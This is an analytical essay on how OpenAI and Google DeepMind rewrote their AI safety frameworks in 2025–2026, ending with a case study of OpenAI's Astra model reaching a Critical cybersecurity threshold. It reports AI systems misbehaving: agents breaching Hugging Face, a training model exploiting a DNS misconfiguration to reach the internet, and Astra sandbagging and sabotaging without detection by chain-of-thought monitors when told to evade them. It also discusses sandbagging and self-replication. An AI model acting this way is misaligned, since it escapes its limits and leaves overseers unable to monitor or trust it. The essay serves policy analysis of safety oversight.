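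The timing is therefore consistent with the measurement problem as an explanation. So is some of the 2025 wording, since OpenAI let its advisory panel make a "holistic judgment" about whether a model had reached a trigger. But Anthropic had already allowed such judgments under a trigger-based policy, as when it required an affirmative case. Poor tests can explain why a company would stop treating scores as decisive, but not why it would add a separate decision about the risk left after safeguards.

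The incentive not to declare a trigger is harder to establish at other companies. Nobody at OpenAI or Google DeepMind described it in 2025, and companies would rarely put such a motive in a framework. It was probably also weaker at OpenAI after April, because a model at the High threshold needed safeguards that OpenAI thought it could build. OpenAI also kept its rule that development would halt at the Critical threshold, the sort of rule that Anthropic later found unworkable.

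More importantly, Anthropic made a different change from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which began requiring someone to find the remaining risk small enough before release. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its existing unilateral promise to keep risk at acceptable levels. Its reasons better explain why a company would give up a burdensome commitment than why the other two added a step to their release decisions.

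Karnofsky's account also makes Anthropic a less useful comparison for judging whether laws, critics and more capable models were enough to change a framework. Anthropic made no major rewrite in 2025, but he was arguing for one during almost the whole year, and he describes the process as long and difficult. Anthropic may have felt the same pressures as its competitors and taken longer to act on them, particularly since so many people regarded its policy as a promise.

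## The wish for flexibility and the pressure of competition

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it expected competitors to carry on without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for competitors in their 2025 frameworks and had left themselves flexibility in other ways. These clauses are consistent with a cynical explanation of the new wording, which is that a company in a hurry would rather promise to use good judgment than promise to stop at a fixed threshold. But several of the clauses also follow from how risk is calculated.

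### What a rival's release allows OpenAI to do

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a section on marginal risk. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could make severe harm more likely and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

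- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, sees the condition as a sign that such a race is coming.

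The framework also lets rivals affect a decision less visibly. Whenever OpenAI's safety panel decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the three conditions don't apply here. If the panel found modest safeguards sufficient because a rival's unprotected model was already available, OpenAI could release its own model without announcing that it had lowered a requirement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarize it.

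### The marginal-risk argument in numbers

Suppose, as in the invented example from the first section, that 100 groups a year attempt an attack. Without AI, 0.1 percent succeed, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. A rival then releases a model with no safeguards that raises the success rate to 0.3 percent, and the expected number rises to 0.3.

If another developer also releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the same 100 groups can choose between two models, but each group's chance of success stays at about 0.3 percent, so the second release adds almost no risk. The world can still expect 0.3 attacks a year, three times as many as without AI.

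The table is based on the assumptions that attackers use whichever model is less protected and that safeguards, where a developer has them, stop 95 percent of attempts to get the model's help.

| Developer A's model | Developer B's model | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | 0.11 |
| Unprotected | Protected | 0.3 |
| Protected | Unprotected | 0.3 |
| Unprotected | Unprotected | 0.3 |

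If both models have safeguards, the first developer to drop them adds 0.19 attacks a year, more than nine times the invented tolerance of 0.02. The other developer can then drop its own without adding any risk. After that, each can truthfully report that its model adds no attacks, because restoring its safeguards alone would prevent none. Neither report includes the 0.2 attacks a year that the two models cause between them. Ten developers could all make the same argument, leaving everyone only as protected as the weakest developer's safeguards allow.

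The reasoning holds if the models are equally capable, because safeguards would then block legitimate biologists without preventing any attacks. But developers usually release a new flagship because it is better than what is available. If the new model raised the success rate to 0.4 percent, releasing it without safeguards would add 0.1 attacks a year, five times the tolerance, no matter how reckless the rival had been.

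The argument also depends on the rival's model staying available. If the rival added effective safeguards after six months, the other developer's unprotected model would account for about 0.1 attacks in the rest of that year and 0.2 in every year after. The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, since nobody can recall them.

### How far OpenAI's conditions prevent a race

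OpenAI's first condition would not stop it from dropping its safeguards after an equally capable rival had done so. In the example, dropping them leaves the overall risk at 0.3 attacks a year, so the condition is met. The condition would stop OpenAI from dropping safeguards on a more capable model.

Public acknowledgement would at least make the decision embarrassing for both OpenAI and its rival. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this gave developers good incentives, because a company that behaved recklessly would give its competitors permission to do the same and would get the blame. He also wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it had done.

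The requirement to stay more protective is the strictest of the three. If two developers both followed it and measured safeguards the same way, they couldn't push each other into weaker and weaker safeguards, because the less protective developer could never cite the other as a reason to weaken its own. But the minimum it sets is only relative to rivals. If a rival's safeguards stop no attempts, a developer can meet the requirement with safeguards that stop 10 percent, and attackers will use the rival's model.

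Developers may also disagree about whose safeguards are better. Suppose one company has strong filters and sells to anybody, while another has weaker filters but checks its customers' identities. Each could sincerely believe that the other is less protective and lower its own safeguards in response. To prevent this, thezvi suggested that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's and that OpenAI should match all of the rival's protections and add more, with a trusted third party to check. OpenAI promised to share information, but it didn't promise to let an outsider decide. It also didn't specify in the section whether it would have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

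### Google DeepMind's broader allowances

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind attaches fewer conditions to the same argument. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it says, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Its example is a rival's model with less effective safeguards than Google's, so it seems to expect its own safeguards to be better, but it doesn't require this. It also doesn't promise to announce that a rival's weakness affected its decision.

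The company also considers how widely it will release a model. This is a sound way to estimate risk, because a small private release reduces the number of attackers who can get help. If only 2 of the 100 groups could get access, even an unprotected model would add 0.004 attacks a year, assuming no rival offered the same help.

Past incidents are a less reliable guide. Google DeepMind says that frequent misuse in the past would call for stronger safeguards, and little misuse for weaker ones. But when incidents are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of 0.3 a year, there is still a 74 percent chance (e^−0.3) of a year without one.

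Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against theft of a model's weights for each trigger, but it can accept a lower level if it judges that adequate. It might do so because its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay ahead of the rival, but Google DeepMind only has to match other developers, so two companies with Google DeepMind's rule could each cite the other while both remained below the recommended level. Google DeepMind might also accept a lower level because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, in which case protecting them from theft would be pointless.

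Google DeepMind describes proportionality as central to deciding whether safeguards are good enough. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This could mean only that larger risks need stronger safeguards, or it could mean that the company may stop adding safeguards once they hold back innovation too much. The framework has no rule for how much risk to accept for the sake of innovation.

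The company weighed security against innovation when it recommended security levels. For its cyber trigger, it chose level 2 on a scale modeled on one from the research organization RAND, and wrote that higher levels "and the resulting costs to innovation" were probably unwarranted. For a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers, it recommended level 4 despite "substantial innovation costs", but emphasized that the whole field would have to adopt it.

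In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its security recommendation for cyber to a new level, 2+, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It kept the sentence about the drawbacks for innovation and the clauses about competitors and about security it "otherwise" judges adequate. So the same principle of proportionality supported one level of security in September 2025 and a higher one seven months later.

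Version 3.1 also added an exception for small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For these, the company may skip its assessment of dangerous capabilities if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a trigger.

### Who makes the final decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject them, makes the final decision on each release, and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the panel, so the panel can't "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice. The leadership also appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

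The panel has instructions to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The board is the main check on the chief executive and can review and reverse a decision.

This arrangement can't explain the 2025 change, because the first version already included the provision on filibusters, as thezvi notes. But it matters more under the new rule. In 2023 the leadership could overrule the panel, but releasing a model that still scored "high" after safeguards would have contradicted the published ceiling. Under version 2, the leadership can disagree with the panel about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and outsiders have no ceiling to compare the decision with.

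### Release schedules and the reporting of April 2025

OpenAI gave faster releases as its second reason for the rewrite. Advances in reasoning models let it improve a model with less new training, so it was releasing models "more often than ever" and wanted automated tests that could keep up. OpenAI also mentioned that more companies were reaching the frontier, though it presented this as a reason to share its thinking and advocate for better protection across the industry.

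News reports made the pressure sound more harmful. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight staff members and outside testers said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, instead of the usual several months. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week as the new framework, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Marcus told them that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions.

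Marcus was inferring OpenAI's motive from outside the company. The testers had direct knowledge, but they were describing events before the rewrite, when the 2023 framework was still in force. Their account is good evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry. It also suggests that capability triggers hadn't prevented the hurry, so it is less clear why OpenAI would need to replace its release rule to move faster.

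The removal of persuasion from the framework is more suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. Under the old rule, OpenAI could not have released a model rated one level higher unless safeguards brought the score back down. But there is also an innocent explanation. A safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define as a danger than help with a weapon. Either way, OpenAI could have dropped persuasion and kept its old rule for everything else.

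### The room that capability triggers already left

A developer that uses a capability trigger chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, interprets the results, and can change the policy. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed all of this, so a company that only wanted discretion already had a good deal of it.

The strictest trigger that OpenAI kept was also a firm constraint only while the company left both the trigger and the required response unchanged. Version 2 committed OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but let OpenAI decide what was adequate. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A month later, OpenAI's *Path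 to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards with which the company would release it.

A better version of the argument from flexibility is that the new rule makes discretion less visible. Suppose a model still scored "high" in biology after OpenAI had added good monitoring and restricted access. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to hold the model back, break its own policy or publicly amend it. Under version 2, it can approve a Safeguards Report. OpenAI might reach the same decision under either rule, but journalists would notice an amendment, while the approval could pass as routine.

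This advantage is real, but even a company with no competitors would have had a reason to change the old rule, which was badly designed for such a model. Rerunning the capability tests would have missed the effect of both safeguards, and OpenAI called that method "flawed" in its change log.

### Duties that a company in a hurry would not want

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safety requirements. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, version 2 of OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself to be in place before the company uses it internally at large scale. Google DeepMind began to require a safety-case review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Companies use their best models internally to build the next ones, so both rules could slow a company down where speed would help it most in a race.

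These duties are weaker evidence than they seem, because most apply only after a model reaches a trigger, and company staff decide whether the company has met them. Google DeepMind may also have added its rule because the EU code covers development and internal use. Still, a company that only wanted more flexibility could have left internal use out of its framework in April 2025, when the code was still a draft.

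OpenAI has since shown that it will sometimes use its discretion to slow down. After an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, Free Press Journal reported. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. But these measures came sixteen months after the 2025 rewrite and under intense scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted when it made that change.

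### Whether discretion was the motive

A company that gains discretion from a clause didn't necessarily write it for that reason. The competitor clauses may even be a result of the shift rather than a cause. The harm that a model adds depends on what competitors have released, so a developer that judges risk has to decide how to treat its rivals' models, whether or not it feels commercial pressure. A developer that uses capability triggers can leave those models out, because they don't affect what its own model can do.

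Anthropic had an exception for reckless competitors from 2023 and widened it in 2024, within a framework based on capability triggers. A company that worried about falling behind could therefore add such an exception without changing how it decided on releases.

Google DeepMind's "balancing safety with innovation" and OpenAI's preference for "non-disruptive" recommendations are the phrases hardest to explain as risk assessment, because a safeguard's cost to the company is not part of an attack's likelihood or severity. They do show that both companies cared about the cost of safety measures. That concern is normal, and regulators in other industries accept it, usually with a rule for how much cost is too much.

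Direct evidence of motive would have to come from early drafts, accounts by the people who wrote the frameworks, or a pattern of invoking the clauses whenever a launch was at stake. Karnofsky gave such an account for Anthropic, but nobody has published one for the 2025 rewrites at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI drew attention to its most controversial clause by stating in the announcement of version 2 that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That openness suggests the company was not trying to hide a loophole, though it may still have wanted one.

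## Whether the new wording loosened or tightened commitments

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave up some commitments in 2025 and took on others. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking one category of risk but promised safeguards for some models that only its own staff would use. The strictest rule it kept was to halt development of a model at the Critical level, and its GPT-6 Astra model tested that rule in 2026.

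### Four things a commitment can do

A commitment in a safety framework can cover a risk, fix a test, require an action and let outsiders check compliance. Suppose a company promises to look for signs that its models could help people make weapons. This covers a risk, but the company could use any test it liked. If it adds that a score above 50 percent on a particular test counts as dangerous, it has fixed the test, but it could still release a model that scored 90 percent. A promise to hold back such a model requires an action, and if the company publishes the scores, outsiders can check whether it kept that promise.

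A rewrite can strengthen some of these and weaken others, and both companies' rewrites did.

| What the commitment does | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Covers a risk | Google DeepMind added triggers for harmful manipulation and, in 2026, for less than severe harm | OpenAI dropped persuasion and stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Fixes a test | OpenAI must set a target for each safeguard; Google DeepMind removed "for example" from its conditions for accepting a risk | OpenAI dropped the "medium" ceiling; neither company defined an acceptable level of risk |
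| Requires an action | Both companies added conditions for some internal uses | OpenAI can release a model that still scores "high" on capability tests |
| Lets outsiders check | OpenAI promised to publish information about the safeguards on High models | OpenAI dropped the grades that showed a model's progress towards High |

The change in the first row matters most because a company that stops covering a risk also drops every test, action and disclosure attached to it.

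### Persuasion and the other risks OpenAI moved

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework so that persuasion test results can no longer block a release. Previously, a "high" grade could. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with the rest through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

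Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive to me" on his blog, thezvi. He pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. He agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI too, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

In the same rewrite, OpenAI also created a list of Research Categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Persuasion seems to belong on that list. It is hard to measure, and its effects may build up slowly, so it could fail OpenAI's tests of being measurable and immediate and still be dangerous. By leaving persuasion off both the tracked list and the research list, OpenAI implied that it was unlikely to cause severe harm at all, which is a much stronger claim than that it failed those tests, and one the company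 gave little argument for.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. It reasoned that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to think a chatbot adds less to nuclear risk than to biological risk. But the old framework had grades for these weapons and a ceiling for release, while the new one has no threshold for them and offers only a "potential response" of stronger safeguards worked out with the US government.

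OpenAI also split up its old category for model autonomy. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help moved to the research list. If OpenAI found that ability in a model, its listed response would be to start tracking the ability. The list also includes sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI promised to study these and share summaries where feasible, but did not set a level at which it would hold back a model.

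The framework also limits which models it covers. OpenAI assesses a release if the model might reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". This avoids repeating work for every small update, but models can become much more capable after reaching High. In the earlier invented example, a fivefold rise in uplift meant that safeguards had to stop 98 percent of attempts instead of 90, so a report written for the weaker model wouldn't justify releasing the stronger one. OpenAI says it will assess updates with unexpectedly large gains, so the risk of releasing a stronger model under an outdated report is probably small if staff notice such gains in time.

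### Google DeepMind's lower tier

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. However, Google DeepMind still calls that trigger "exploratory".

The lower triggers in version 3.1 tighten commitments more clearly, because a governance body now has to accept the remaining risk from some models that needed no such review under version 3.0. But the framework doesn't define the boundary between significant and severe harm, and it has no lower trigger for cyberattacks or manipulation.

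The company can accept a model that reaches the lower trigger for stealth and situational awareness if staff show that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if they judge the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgment is less convincing than it looks because it would rely partly on how the model behaves in tests, and a model reaches this trigger only if it is good at noticing its circumstances and hiding what it does.

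### Tests with no pass mark

As written, OpenAI's new approach to safeguards is stricter than the one it replaced, because staff have to set a target for each safeguard. The company suggests useful measures, such as how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak or how many accounts a tester can open undetected. Capability tests also have to use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available tools, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

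OpenAI describes all its examples of safeguards as illustrations, not a checklist, and it can set a different target for each release. An outsider who learned that OpenAI took four days to fix a jailbreak couldn't tell from the framework whether that met the target.

This was Stein-Perlman's main complaint. In the subtitle of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he calls the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Both judgments can hold because OpenAI now measures better things than it did in 2023 but no longer has a fixed pass mark.

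Google DeepMind made its conditions for accepting a risk firmer in version 3.1 by removing "for example" from them. In that version, the company says it will deem a risk acceptable "if" the conditions hold, which doesn't strictly mean it will reject a risk if they fail. A later section contains the stronger rule that external releases take place "only after" a governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable.

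The conditions are as flexible as before. They allow weaker security and do not define an acceptable level of risk. Removing "for example" therefore ruled out unlisted reasons but had little effect on how staff apply the listed ones.

Google DeepMind may also raise the threshold for an early-warning alert after a model passes it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the trigger and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense for an alert that goes off for every new model, as the one for cyberattacks had begun to do. But the alert is supposed to leave a safety margin, and each increase shrinks that margin if staff have misjudged how far the model is from the trigger.

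### Required safeguards inside the company

Both companies extended their rules to models that only their own staff use. Stein-Perlman considered this the best part of OpenAI's rewrite. The old framework had a single sentence on alignment, which he found "extremely frustrating", while version 2 prominently addressed the danger of a misaligned model used internally. But he thought its proposed safeguards against this were inadequate, and he was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

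In version 2, OpenAI specifically requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use at only one High threshold, the one for cybersecurity. For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls at High. This omission is odd because a model at that level would be doing the work of a mid-career engineer for every researcher, with access to the company's code and experiments. For any High model that can also carry out long tasks on its own, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards, but only as a potential response.

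Google DeepMind's rule on reviewing internal use of models that speed up AI research originally applied to "large-scale" use. In version 3.1, the company changed this to "high-risk" use, which it defines as uses, such as building its security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable severe threats. The new test seems better, because a few engineers who let a model rewrite the company's security systems may create more danger than thousands of employees who use it to summarize meetings. The new test also gives the company more discretion, because judging which uses are dangerous is harder than counting users.

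### What outsiders can check

For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish its tests, its results in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. For a model rated High, it also promises to publish information about the safeguards, with any redactions it considers necessary.

OpenAI's commitments to independent testing are conditional. It will have outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities "when available and feasible", if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing. It will have them test the safeguards if it thinks that is warranted and good testers are available. Its safety panel "may opt" to ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI could publish no outside evaluation for years without breaking any of these commitments, although in practice it has used outside testers, including SecureBio for ChatGPT agent.

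Removing "low" and "medium" also removed some information. thezvi accepts that the grades had little practical effect, but valued them as a scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was. A reader who saw a model move from low to medium knew that the next step would matter. Under version 2, a model far below High has the same status as one just short of it, and the reader has to work out the difference from test scores.

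OpenAI's employees can check somewhat more than the public can. They may request a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, except for very sensitive material, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. Google DeepMind's main promise is that it "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities, where that would help, if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This wouldn't cover a model whose safeguards the company considered adequate, though an outside opinion would be most useful in that case.

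### The rules in force when Astra reached Critical

Version 2 committed OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

Astra reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had made the update it expected to make to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that the model met the threshold, and it repeated version 2's two criteria almost word for word. The announcement linked to the April 2025 framework, so version 2 was evidently still in force, and its appendix on safeguards covered only High models. OpenAI had said that it expected to make the update but hadn't promised to, so missing it didn't break a commitment. But the company then had to decide what a Critical model required while it was preparing to release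 one.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would revise the framework.

The evidence that Astra had reached the threshold was much stronger than the evidence on biology a year earlier. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating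 system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

### What OpenAI paused

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face; Astra is not involved |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
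| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra Critical and finds its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI reported only a partial halt. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, on the latest models meant for release. The pause included some of Astra's training, but its purpose was to make OpenAI's research systems more secure after the Hugging Face breach. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. On 18 August, some Astra training and tests met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were still on hold.

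Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework, however, uses the word "halt". Whether OpenAI broke this rule depends on when the rule began to apply.

If the halt applied from 1 September, OpenAI can say that it complied. By then it required a Critical cyber model's safeguards to prevent malicious users from developing attacks with the model, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards did both, so on this reading the halt ended as soon as it began. However, the published requirements are goals with no stated level of success, so it is debatable whether they amount to a specified standard.

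If the rule applied from 7 August, OpenAI broke it, because Astra's development continued in part for the next three and a half weeks. This reading has some support, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, and Anthropic's old policy treated a model as having reached a trigger unless staff could show it was safely below it. But version 2 doesn't apply that principle to the Critical level. It requires extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI added them. For instance, staff monitored every use of Astra with tools, not just its training and tests.

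The first reading fits the text better. It also reveals a flaw in the rule, because OpenAI decides both when the evidence is strong enough to declare a model Critical and when its safeguards are specified well enough to continue. It can make both decisions on the same day, as it did with Astra. The threshold still made a difference, since OpenAI announced its concern the day after its staff reached the conclusion, well before it had to, and the strictest security requirements applied to Astra because the model might be Critical.

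Some rules OpenAI adopted that summer were also more exact than anything in its framework. The company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to stop the work. These rules set a fixed test and a required action, though outsiders can't easily check either.

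### The argument for releasing Astra

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it later to more people who defend computer systems. It acknowledged that the restriction would delay some legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

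The case for release addressed both malicious users and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. OpenAI also used classifiers and account checks, and gave users it considered risky a version that refused more.

To test Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of a clean record over 100 tests (0.97^100), and Astra runs far more than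 100 tasks a day.

Monitoring was the second layer of protection against the model's own actions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that it had become less effective. The monitors partly rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to hide, and that overall Astra was less likely to break security rules.

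The two findings can interact. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 of them.

| Model | Flags | Share caught | Actual cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90 | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| New model, equally easy to monitor | 45 | 90% | 50 | 5 |
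| New model, harder to monitor | 45 | 60% | 75 | 30 |

In the last row, the number of flags halves and the number of missed cases triples. Nothing suggests that Astra's figures were this bad, and OpenAI had other evidence that the model was better behaved. But a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behavior when the model has become better at avoiding being flagged.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the standard in version 2 of the framework. It published the drawback along with the improvements, as a good risk assessment should. But the framework set no minimum level of monitorability, or of anything else, below which OpenAI would have held Astra back.

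### How the 2023 rule would have treated Astra

OpenAI defended the 2025 rewrite mainly by arguing that safety would come to depend more on "real-world safeguards" than on a model's grade. Astra is a good test of this claim because the old and new rules would have handled it differently.

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have regraded Astra with its safeguards on and released it only at "medium" or below. The public version might have passed, since it refused most of the dangerous requests the tests would have contained. The version for cybersecurity testers could not have passed, because it was meant to do the things that earned the high grade. The old rule might therefore have allowed the release to millions of people while blocking the one to a small, selected group that wanted to fix security flaws. This supports OpenAI's view that the old method was badly designed.

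The 2025 definition of Critical was stricter than the old one, and it led OpenAI to announce that it had a Critical model. The old definition required exploits for all software, so Astra might have counted only as "high" under it, and OpenAI could then have continued development without a halt.

The rewrite gave OpenAI a better way to think about safeguards, but the old ceiling would have been easier for outsiders to check. In September 2026, the company could report worse monitorability and a 91.5 percent refusal rate and call the result sufficient, and readers had no published standard for challenging that conclusion.

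### Changes after the release

OpenAI soon went further than its framework required. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfiguration in the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. If OpenAI receives information that its safeguards aren't working as expected, Version 2 commits it only to check that information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

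OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the company's safety practices. By then OpenAI was introducing safety cases that required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it accepted that this would slow releases. It had cut off its training environments from the live internet and built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

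These measures are tighter than the 2025 text in almost every respect, but they describe OpenAI's practices, and the company could relax most of them without amending any published commitment until it replaces version 2 of its framework. It doesn't appear to have published a successor by the end of November, three months after it said it would revise the framework. Meanwhile, it has continued to expand Astra's uses. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

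On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide rules that resemble the original capability triggers. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна. OpenAI wanted the rules to apply to all leading developers so that cautious companies wouldn't lose out commercially. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough, the area in which Astra had done worse than its predecessor.
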